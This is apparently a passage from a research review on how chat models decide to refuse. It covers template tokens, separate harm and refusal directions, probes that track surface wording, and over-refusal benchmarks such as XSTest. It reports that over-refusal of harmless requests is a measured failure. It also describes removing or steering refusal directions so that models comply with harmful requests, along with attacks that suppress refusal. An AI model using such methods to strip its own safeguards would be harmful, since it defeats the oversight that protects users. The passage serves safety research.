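| Plain chat template | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Added instructions | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

All the models in the last column received the same text at test time, yet the rate was 18.08% if fine-tuning had also used the safety prompt and about 1% if it had not. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding it afterwards. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, this change reduced the rate from 27.00% to 4.50% and kept most of the improvement in mathematics.

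Learning to comply under one format evidently carries over only partly to another. But "template" has a wider meaning here than in Leong and colleagues' work. The plain template and the one with the safety prompt have the same tokens after the request and differ only in what comes before it, so the tokens that Leong and colleagues studied cannot explain the contrast between 18.08% and 1.08%. A mismatch between training and testing also doesn't always protect the model, since the one trained with the plain template did worse with added instructions than with the plain template. Lyu and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

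A comparison that does change the markers gives a similar result. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model without markers, its harmful-answer rate was 40.08% in that format but 7.83% once they restored them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* extends the result to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. All the training data were harmless, and all the tests used the normal chat template. On one benchmark, Gemma-2-2B's harmful-answer rate rose from 16.04% to 51.36% after distillation with the chat template, but only to 19.18% after distillation without it. Training with the template also shifted the model's refusal direction and made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate internally, so the damage in this case went beyond the first words of the answer.

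How well a safety repair works can also depend on the format. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), Llama 2 still gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time after one existing repair method when the repair used the same template as the damaging fine-tuning, and 46.3% of the time when the defender used the bare request instead.

### The last place to compute

Finding a decision at the template tokens may be weak evidence of how the model reached it. The model processes these tokens last before it answers, so it must have decided how to begin by the final one. The decision would appear there whether the model recognised harm in every form or only checked for dangerous words. On this reading, Leong and colleagues found where chat models prepare their answers in general, including decisions about safety.

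Leong and colleagues' patching experiment partly answers this, because it did not patch the last template token. That token can attend directly to the request, and the architecture does not force it to rely on the template tokens between them. But those tokens come after the whole request, so they are a convenient place to store a summary of it.

A small test by Leong and colleagues suggests that other tokens can play the same role in refusal as the template tokens. They added a quotation mark to the end of two prompts for Gemma-2-2B, one about a bomb and one about a cake. Patching at the quotation mark in the middle layers strongly affected refusal, much as patching at the template tokens did. They interpret the quotation mark as an extension of the template region. The result fits the innocent reading at least as well, since a quotation mark has no special role in safety training and models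 are known to store information at punctuation.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view with a method that searches for small sets of activation changes that make a model refuse again after a successful attack. The paper reports that the method mostly selected tokens of the request in early layers and template tokens in middle layers, though in the middle layers it still selected some punctuation inside the request.

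The largest effect may come before the template. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*) used 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one. Refusal was most likely when they patched the middle layers just after the harmful word, for example at a question mark. The effect weakened at later positions, then partly recovered at the last one. This counts against the idea that only the template tokens hold the decision. It doesn't show that the decision happens at the question mark, because information placed there can spread to every later token, including the template.

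Zhang and colleagues' comparison of inserted tokens is the best evidence that location alone can't explain the header's role. They inserted either part of the header or an ordinary newline at the same point in an answer, so each was the last position where the model could compute before continuing. Harm was much easier to detect at the header tokens. But the header, unlike a newline, also signals that a new answer is about to start, so this advantage may come from preparing to answer in general rather than from anything specific to safety.

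Reasoning models offer another test, because their chain of thought separates the request from the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered such models at the template tokens after the request and at the markers that end the reasoning. With the original reasoning held fixed, steering reversed at most 39% of refusals at the template tokens and 43% at the end-of-reasoning markers. Without the original reasoning, the figure for the template tokens rose to 70%. So the written reasoning helps sustain the refusal, and the tokens after the request affect the answer less when they are no longer next to it. The innocent reading predicts this, but it also predicts that steering at the end of the reasoning should work much better than it did.

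Leong and colleagues patched the template tokens and measured only compliance. A direct test of whether template anchoring is specific to safety would patch the tokens in the same way and measure an unrelated choice, such as the language or format of the answer. If other choices changed just as much, template anchoring would be a general feature of how chat models start their answers. The stray "A simple math problem!" suggests that it is at least partly general.

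## The view that models hold a concept of harm separate from refusal

Researchers who hold this view argue that a chat model separately computes how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it. Models usually refuse the requests they represent as harmful and answer the rest, so most experiments can't distinguish the two computations. The evidence that they are separate comes from requests where this pattern fails, and from interventions that seem to change one computation without changing the other.

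### What the refusal direction left open

Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found stops refusals, and adding it causes them, but the direction could represent either harm or refusal itself. When it was added, Gemma-7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The direction may represent harm, in which case adding it made the model treat yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse, or it may represent refusal, in which case the model began to decline and then gave the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal. The requests used to compute the direction don't help to distinguish these explanations, because harm and refusal coincide in nearly all of them. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and accept that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name.

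One of the smaller experiments by Arditi and colleagues weakly suggests that models represent harm separately from refusal. When they added a string that stops the model from refusing to harmful requests, the signal along the refusal direction in Qwen-1.8B fell to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high. They contrast this with earlier work in which a measure of harmfulness barely changed under such strings, which would make sense if the two studies had measured different things. But they tested only one string on one small model.

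The direction may not account for all of refusal either. After a permanent edit removed it, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests. The rate was only 22.6% when the edited model had Meta's default system prompt, standing instructions that include safety guidelines.

### Harm at one token, behaviour at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Northeastern and Stanford, compares activations at the last instruction token and the last token of the chat template that follows it. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request. The researchers had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens after the instruction, and wanted to know what changes between the two positions.

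They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two of the groups contain the model's correct responses, and their mean activations serve as reference points: μ for refused harmful requests and ν for accepted harmless ones. The other two groups contain its mistakes. For a mistake with activation h, one of the measures is

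s = cos(h, μ) − cos(h, ν),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

| The model's mistake | Closer to, at the last instruction token | Closer to, at the final template token |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
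| Refused a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Requests group by harm at the last instruction token and by whether the model refuses or complies at the final template token. The researchers repeated the check at the other template tokens and at the tokens just before the template. The last instruction token was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused were both grouped correctly by harm in every model. The harm signal therefore also depends on position, so this finding is narrower than a representation of harm that the model could use anywhere.

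The researchers raise an objection to their own interpretation, which is that the model might comply with a harmful request because the final template token also represents harm but wrongly marks the request as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, although the error would have to arise within a few template tokens, after the model had represented the harm correctly at the end of the request.

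### How far apart the two directions are

To test for a causal effect, the researchers subtracted the harmless cluster centre from the harmful one at the last instruction token to get a harm direction. Adding it made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, as adding the refusal direction does. Yet the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

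That cosine compares vectors from different token positions, and activations can differ between positions for reasons unrelated to harm or refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, suggest how much the choice of position matters. Harmful and harmless requests lay about five standard deviations apart along the harm direction at the last instruction token. This direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the text, but 0.977 with one from the same token. The 0.977 isn't a fair comparison either, because the two same-token directions came from overlapping sets of requests and were almost bound to be similar.

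### The reply-inversion test

Both directions make a model refuse, so telling them apart requires a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. In the reply-inversion test, the prompt states what the user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

When asked whether a user's request to make a cake is harmful, the model answers "No" without steering. Adding the harm direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The harm direction also makes the model decline ordinary harmless requests, so it can't simply favour refusing words or agreeing words. A change in how harmful the request seems would explain both of the harm direction's effects.

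The table sets this beside the researchers' second example, a user who wants to make a bomb.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The researchers conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly does not. The cake example is poor evidence for the claim about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and a push towards "No" could not change it. The bomb example is better evidence that the directions differ, because adding the harm direction should have kept the answer at "Certainly". But adding the refusal direction did change the model's stated judgment in that example,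 since the model now denied that a bomb could cause harm. The researchers explain this as a direct push towards words with a refusing meaning.

Readers of the researchers' online summary questioned what "refusal" means here, since in this test it means the answer "No" but elsewhere in the work it means phrases such as "Sorry". One reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that the direction makes refusing words more likely and that the context determines which ones. They would expect a mixture of outright refusals and replies like "No" if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers. They left open whether models have any concept of declining beyond producing such words.

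That reply partly supports both explanations of refusal, because the harm direction behaves like a representation of harm, while the refusal direction, as the researchers describe it, resembles a verbal habit.

### A retest with random directions

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb its replies. A fair test of the harm direction therefore compares

x′ = x + c d̂ with x′ = x + c û,

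where d̂ is the unit vector along the harm direction, û is a random unit vector and c is the same length in both cases. If random directions change as many answers, the effect has nothing to do with harm.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the reply-inversion test on newer models. The harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a further Llama run that used equal lengths and random directions for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore rests the causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

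The original experiments used earlier Llama and Qwen models, so the retest doesn't overturn them. But it leaves the causal evidence weaker than the original paper suggests, since steering changed a third of the replies in one newer model.

Failures of this kind are easy to miss because a faulty measurement still produces a plausible number. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six examples. In one, a test measured how much of a direction lies within the part of activation space that represents moral content. At the final template token of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for the top 5% of random directions. A low score for the refusal direction at that token would have looked like evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality,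 even though the test could not have detected a connection there.

### A detector built on the harm signal

If a model represents harm even when it complies, developers could use that representation to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The researchers at Northeastern and Stanford built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content.

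The largest reported difference between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 is on persuasion prompts, which present a harmful request as a persuasive appeal. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that Qwen2 complied with, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8%. So for three quarters of these prompts, Qwen2's activations still resembled those for harmful requests, even though it complied.

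These prompts were all harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the figure means little without a test on harmless requests. The researchers report that Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. On other kinds of attack, Latent Guard was competitive with Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better, so persuasion was a favourable test for it.

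The refusal signal was low across the attacks overall, but the harm signal stayed high for only some of them. Some attacks seem to suppress refusal directly, while others may also lead the model to represent the request as less harmful. The detector is applied only to the request, so it doesn't show whether the signal lasts once the model begins to answer.

### Transfer between languages

A model that refuses because of what a request means should use much the same internal signals in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this for the refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate, computed refusal directions from some of the languages, and removed those directions while the model answered in others.

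The models were much safer in some languages than in others to begin with. Of 572 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied with 0.4%, 7.9% and 56.6%.

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language. When a direction from German, Chinese or Thai was removed instead, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B complied with around 90% or more of the harmful requests in every language except Yoruba, in which Wang and colleagues did not consider the models safety-trained. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba still rose from about 58% to over 90%, so its refusals there seem to have used the same mechanism.

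A direction computed from Thai requests can't depend on the English words "I" or "Sorry". This counts against the narrowest version of the position explanation, in which training attached refusal to a few English openings. But Wang and colleagues took their direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt, where it does not separate harm from refusal. It could be a general signal for declining, with no information about harm. The requests were also translations of one another, so the experiment varied the language but not the subject.

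Wang and colleagues then found that the refusal directions in the models' activations were roughly parallel across languages, but that the models often failed to separate harmful from harmless requests in languages other than English. They conclude that this poor separation weakens the refusal signal and leaves the models vulnerable to attack. If so, a model that complies with a harmful request in Yoruba may be able to refuse in that language but doesn't represent the harm strongly enough to trigger refusal. Separate signals for harm and refusal explain this more easily than a single signal does.

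### One direction or many

The evidence is mixed on whether one concept of harm covers fraud, violence and hate speech. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. One would expect this if many kinds of harm fed into a shared response.

*harmfulness directions in olmo 1* computes a direction in OLMo 3 7B for each of seven categories of harm from 1,000 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse are similar. Those for discrimination and hate speech are less similar, and the one for privacy violation differs most. All seven share a component but are distinct.

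Shah and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025). They trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each narrow kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. They then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. The effective rank K is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ,

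where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix of directions, in descending order, and τ is the share of the total that the first m components must cover. With τ at 0.95, K was 1 in every layer but one.

An effective rank of 1 still leaves some room for differences between categories. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common vector and a part of its own, that the separate parts are perpendicular to the common vector and to one another, and that each is ρ times as long as the common vector. The first component then covers

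(1 + ρ²/55) / (1 + ρ²)

of the total, which stays above 0.95 until ρ reaches about 0.23. The part specific to each category could be nearly a quarter as long as the common part, and the calculation would still return one dimension.

The part that the directions have in common may not represent harm either. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten harmless ones from a general collection, so the directions also share whatever else distinguishes the two sources. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources but only 65% on other datasets. Some of the words that activated them most, such as "say" and "stopped", have no obvious link to harm.

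Tests of what the shared direction does are inconclusive. Removing all 55 directions at five layers only changed the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 89% to 91%. If refusal depended on these directions, one would expect that share to fall. But when Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe, it was again highly accurate, so the model may have kept the information elsewhere. Steering along the shared direction had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of one attack from 94% to 50%. However, the sign of such a direction is mathematically arbitrary, so the steering could have made the requests look either more or less harmful.

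Similarity between directions can also be an artefact of the model. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations at content tokens and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B's, but only 1.4% in OLMo 3's. Among random directions drawn with the same variances and correlations as the activations, the most similar 5% of pairs had cosines of at least 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. These figures are for the residual stream, while Shah and colleagues' main probes used the output of attention, so they don't directly explain the single dimension found with those probes. But they make OLMo 3 the safer model for judging how similar the categories are, and the categories remained distinct in that model.

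Detecting unsafe text well in many domains doesn't settle whether models hold a concept of harm separate from refusal. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri et al., 2026) tested small models in eight domains and 16 languages. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, exceeded 0.90 in finance, regulation and law but reached only the low to mid 0.70s for implicit hate speech. The paper computed a new direction for every domain and every language, so the results don't show that any one direction works across them. Some of the successful models were encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors and don't answer requests. They can't have learned to separate safe from unsafe text through refusal training, so safety training may contribute little to this ability in chat models.

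### Directions before and after safety training

If the two concepts are separate, they may have arisen at different stages of training. OLMo 3's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can check this directly. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* tracks the harm directions across 39 of these checkpoints. Their arrangement settled within the first few thousand steps of pretraining and changed little afterwards. Some of this arrangement was visible before training began, so differences in wording between the prompt sets must account for part of it.

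In an earlier version of the report, Maruyama and Pace ran a more demanding check, testing whether a direction from one checkpoint works in another. Harm directions from about step 80,000 onwards could separate harmful from harmless prompts both later in pretraining and after safety training. Directions from the fine-tuned models also worked on checkpoints from about the same step onwards. The harm directions still changed more at supervised fine-tuning than at any other stage, and the directions for privacy and hate speech then moved closer to the rest.

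The refusal direction seems to be newer than the directions for moral content. Reblitz-Richardson computed a difference between harmful and harmless requests in the OLMo 3 base model and compared it with the refusal direction of the fine-tuned model. The cosine similarity was 0.155, which is low, though random directions seldom exceed 0.07. The directions for moral content had a cosine similarity of 0.757 before and after supervised fine-tuning. This comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the refusal directions come from a template token, which would have had little meaning for the base model, while the moral directions come from ordinary text. Moral content also differs from harm, even if the two overlap.

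*harmfulness directions in olmo 1* tested the finished model on an equal mix of harmful and harmless questions, steering it with harm directions from different checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions. Adding a direction from late pretraining raised refusals modestly, and adding one from after fine-tuning raised them sharply, sometimes to nearly all questions. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only a little. The paper interprets these results to mean that harm is only one of the inputs to refusal.

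That conclusion may be premature, because the effect of removing a direction can depend on the layer and the method. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of layer 19 so that they could no longer add anything along the refusal direction, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero. In a separate test, removing the refusal direction from the activations at layer 16 raised refusals from 62% to 78%. The steering experiment subtracted the harm directions from the activations only at layer 15, so its small effect may be due to that choice and doesn't show how much refusal depends on representing harm.

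## The view that the apparent concept is surface wording

Harmful test requests tend to share alarming words and sentence forms, and many come from the same few public collections. A probe or direction that separates them from harmless requests may therefore detect vocabulary and phrasing rather than harm. A model could respond to this wording at any position in the text, so evidence against the position explanation is not necessarily evidence for the harm explanation.

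### Probes and word counts

The best-known case for this view comes from *False Sense of Security*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last token of the prompt. Each probe learned from one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes classified new prompts from the same two collections with over 98% accuracy.

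The probes' accuracy fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B was trained on a set of harmful questions and on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. It scored 99.4% on prompts from familiar sources, but it classified as harmful only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two standard collections. It also classified 94.6% of the harmless prompts in a new collection correctly, so it was labelling nearly all unfamiliar prompts harmless. One likely reason is that AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

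Wang and colleagues then tried to match the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to a language model and only counts words and short sequences of words. For a prompt in which the word or sequence w occurs n(w) times, its score is

S = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)],

and a positive score means harmful. Its accuracy on familiar sources ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of collections.

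This shows that words alone are enough to separate the collections, so high accuracy on them can't be evidence of a concept. But the probes didn't necessarily use words, since a probe that had found a real representation of harm would also have scored close to 100%. The surface explanation is more plausible given that probes at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94–98% on familiar sources in the three models tested.

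### Keeping the form and removing the harm

To find out what the probes used, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. The table gives the accuracy of a probe on Gemma-3-4B whose harmless training examples came from Dolly, another general collection.

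| Source of the prompts | Original, harmful | Cleaned, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| HarmBench | 99.3% | 25.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100.0% | 37.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 99.3% | 18.0% |

The probe classified 63% to 82% of the harmless sentences as harmful. Across three models and two sets of harmless training prompts, no probe scored above 37% on any cleaned collection, and other kinds of classifier did no better.

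Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to two cues, instructional patterns and trigger words. A probe for harm would flag neither of two harmless requests, "Write a step-by-step guide to growing tomatoes on a balcony" and "Which comedian killed at the wedding?" A probe that relied on instructional patterns would flag the first, which has the form of many harmful test prompts but no alarming word. A probe that relied on trigger words would flag the second, which contains the word "killed" but has a different form.

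To test for instructional patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their harmless meaning but changing their phrasing. Accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, which is evidence that the probes had relied on those patterns. To test for trigger words, they used XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of these requests.

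The cleaning step allows another explanation of the first result. The instructions told GPT-4o to use harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some cleaned prompts must have read like garbled harmful ones. The language model may have partly recovered the original meaning, or the probe may have reacted to the odd English. The probes detected harm poorly either way, but the recovery in accuracy doesn't show whether the odd wording or the instructional pattern mattered, because paraphrasing would have removed both.

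### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

A probe can fail to detect a concept that the model has. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to extract it. But the prompts came from the original collections, which word counts can also separate. The models had no labelled examples from which to learn each collection's quirks, though they could still have relied on alarming words in general. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

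Probes also transfer better when they are trained on more sources. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections and always tested the probe on one it had not seen. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe that ranks prompts well can have a high AUC even if its threshold is in the wrong place. The AUC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore come from training on a single harmful source and using a fixed threshold.

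Even when a probe transfers well, we still can't tell from that what it detects. David and Fomin found that appending an instruction to classify the user's message improved detection, raising the average AUC by almost 4 points in Llama. The gain was nearly the same when the instruction called the classes "A" and "B" as when it called them "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

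### Stock refusals and alarming words

A model could ignore the surface cues that a probe picks up, so it is easier to test whether refusal depends on them by changing the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* divides a typical safety answer into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety answers were written.

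The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after each kind of training. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, so higher figures are better on those two.

| Safety answers in training | AdvBench (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement only | 3% | 48% | 44% |
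| Rationale, then statement | 2% | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, although compliance on a second harmful benchmark rose from 2% to 6%. The other three models followed the same pattern. A one-sentence rationale, about as long as a refusal statement, kept most of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the improvement.

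Moving the stock statement from the start of the answer to the end raised compliance with the harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 60%, even though the words in the training data were almost the same. Models may therefore open with a refusal and rely on superficial cues for the same reason. If one stock phrase is the correct opening for every harmful request, a model can learn when to produce it from whatever feature of the request is easiest to detect. A rationale that names the requested action is harder to produce without using the content of the request. Replacing the stock statement with 15 different wordings brought compliance to 55% on both harmless benchmarks, a smaller improvement than removing the statement.

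The researchers looked for the superficial cues by blanking out one token of the request at a time and measuring the change in the entropy of the answer's first token,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v. A large change means that the blanked token strongly affected how certain the model was about its first word. They sorted the results by hand for 79 XSTest requests. In the model trained with statements and rationales, the influential tokens were risky words in 61% of cases and carried the meaning of the request in only 9%. In the model trained on rationales alone, they carried the meaning in 99%. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as meaningful, and certainty about the first word is only an indirect measure of refusal.

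A keyword experiment tests the link directly by training a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The refusal statement appeared only in the roughly 51 training answers to requests containing the chosen word, and every other safety answer was a rationale. Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" was 88% without any statements in training and 72% when the statements accompanied that word. It fell from 64% to 52% for "steal", from 80% to 70% for "drug", and from 82% to 76% for "kill". The largest fall was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but compliance with those requests also fell to 42% when the statements accompanied any of the other words, so only six points of the fall are specific to "money". With 50 test requests per word, the specific effects are three to eight answers each. All five are in the predicted direction, which is reasonable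 evidence that a model can learn to associate refusal with a word.

### Whether the training objective matters

Developers can also change what the training rewards. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) fine-tuned three base models in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that reason about the request before deciding, and ORPO, a form of preference fine-tuning. The table gives over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest requests and the harmful-answer rate on 420 prompts that include plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack.

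| Model | Measure | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful answers | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful answers | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

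Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did worst on both measures in every model. Reliance on keywords would produce this combination, because a model would refuse harmless requests that contain the keywords and fail to refuse harmful ones that don't. Other faults could produce it too, and Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the vocabulary of the requests. They suggest that the supervised Llama and Gemma models were vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks because their refusals relied on attention heads, but the claim that such heads are sensitive to particular words comes from earlier work.

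The comparison has some weaknesses. ORPO needs a good and a bad answer to each request, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. They counted over-refusals by searching for stock phrases, which may have missed refusals by the models that reason. In all three models, they found that the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. How far a chat model's refusals depend on wording may therefore vary with how developers trained it.

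### Changing single words in released models

Released models are also sensitive to individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that eight open chat models had all answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models refused, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2.

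They then measured how an added word changes the activations just before the answer. For prompt p and word pair w, let D be the activation with an alarming word minus the activation with a neutral word of similar length. They split this difference into

D = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w),

where μ is common to all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B on the word, and I on the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences and B for only 15%, so different alarming words pushed the activations in much the same direction. Adding μ to the activations raised refusals in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered them.

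Researchers can therefore obtain a direction that controls refusal by changing only one word of a prompt, which makes the existence of such a direction weaker evidence that the model has a concept of harm. But adding a word can change what a request appears to mean. In a test with harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in nearly 99% of its refusals, so it may have classified the request as harmful. Replacing a word with a synonym avoids this problem if the meaning stays the same, which Zhang and colleagues checked with language models but not with human readers.

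Replacing the most alarming word with a harmless-sounding synonym lowered refusals on harmful prompts too, by 8 to 23 points across the models. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, no such synonym existed.

### Varying harm and wording separately

These experiments show that wording influences refusal, but not how its influence compares with that of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared the two by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120, based on whether they were harmful and whether they contained words from a list fixed in advance. For each group, Kwon recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused and the score a harm probe gave, on a scale from 0 to 1.

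| Prompts | Refused | Mean probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | 8% | 0.035 |

Kwon summarised the refusals with a logistic regression,

log [P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁H + b₂W,

where P is the probability of refusal, H is 1 for harmful prompts and W is 1 for prompts with alarming words. The estimates were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording. Because Qwen refused every harmful prompt, the test could not detect a small effect of wording on that side. Kwon therefore repeated it on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. That model refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The estimates were 2.83 and 0.55. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, with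 a smaller effect of wording.

This is the most direct reply to the surface view, and it is strong evidence against a simple keyword filter, which would have let through many of the harmful prompts that contained no listed words. It does not test the other cue in *False Sense of Security*. All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and none of the harmless ones did, so the estimate for harm also includes any effect of AdvBench's typical phrasing. The estimate for wording has a similar problem, because the harmless prompts with alarming words all came from XSTest and those without came from Alpaca. Kwon acknowledges this and treats the estimate as an upper bound.

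With a mild forced opening, Qwen refused some of 70 harmful prompts and answered others. The harm probe predicted which it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, while the number of alarming words and the length of the prompt did no better than chance. The sample is small, but the count of alarming words can't explain why Qwen refused some of these prompts and answered others.

Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal uses a feature separate from harm. That claim was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, both computed from XSTest. In XSTest, harm and refusal differ mostly when a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, so the refusal direction had partly captured alarming words. The harm direction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* comes from different prompts and a different method, so the retraction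 doesn't directly undermine it.

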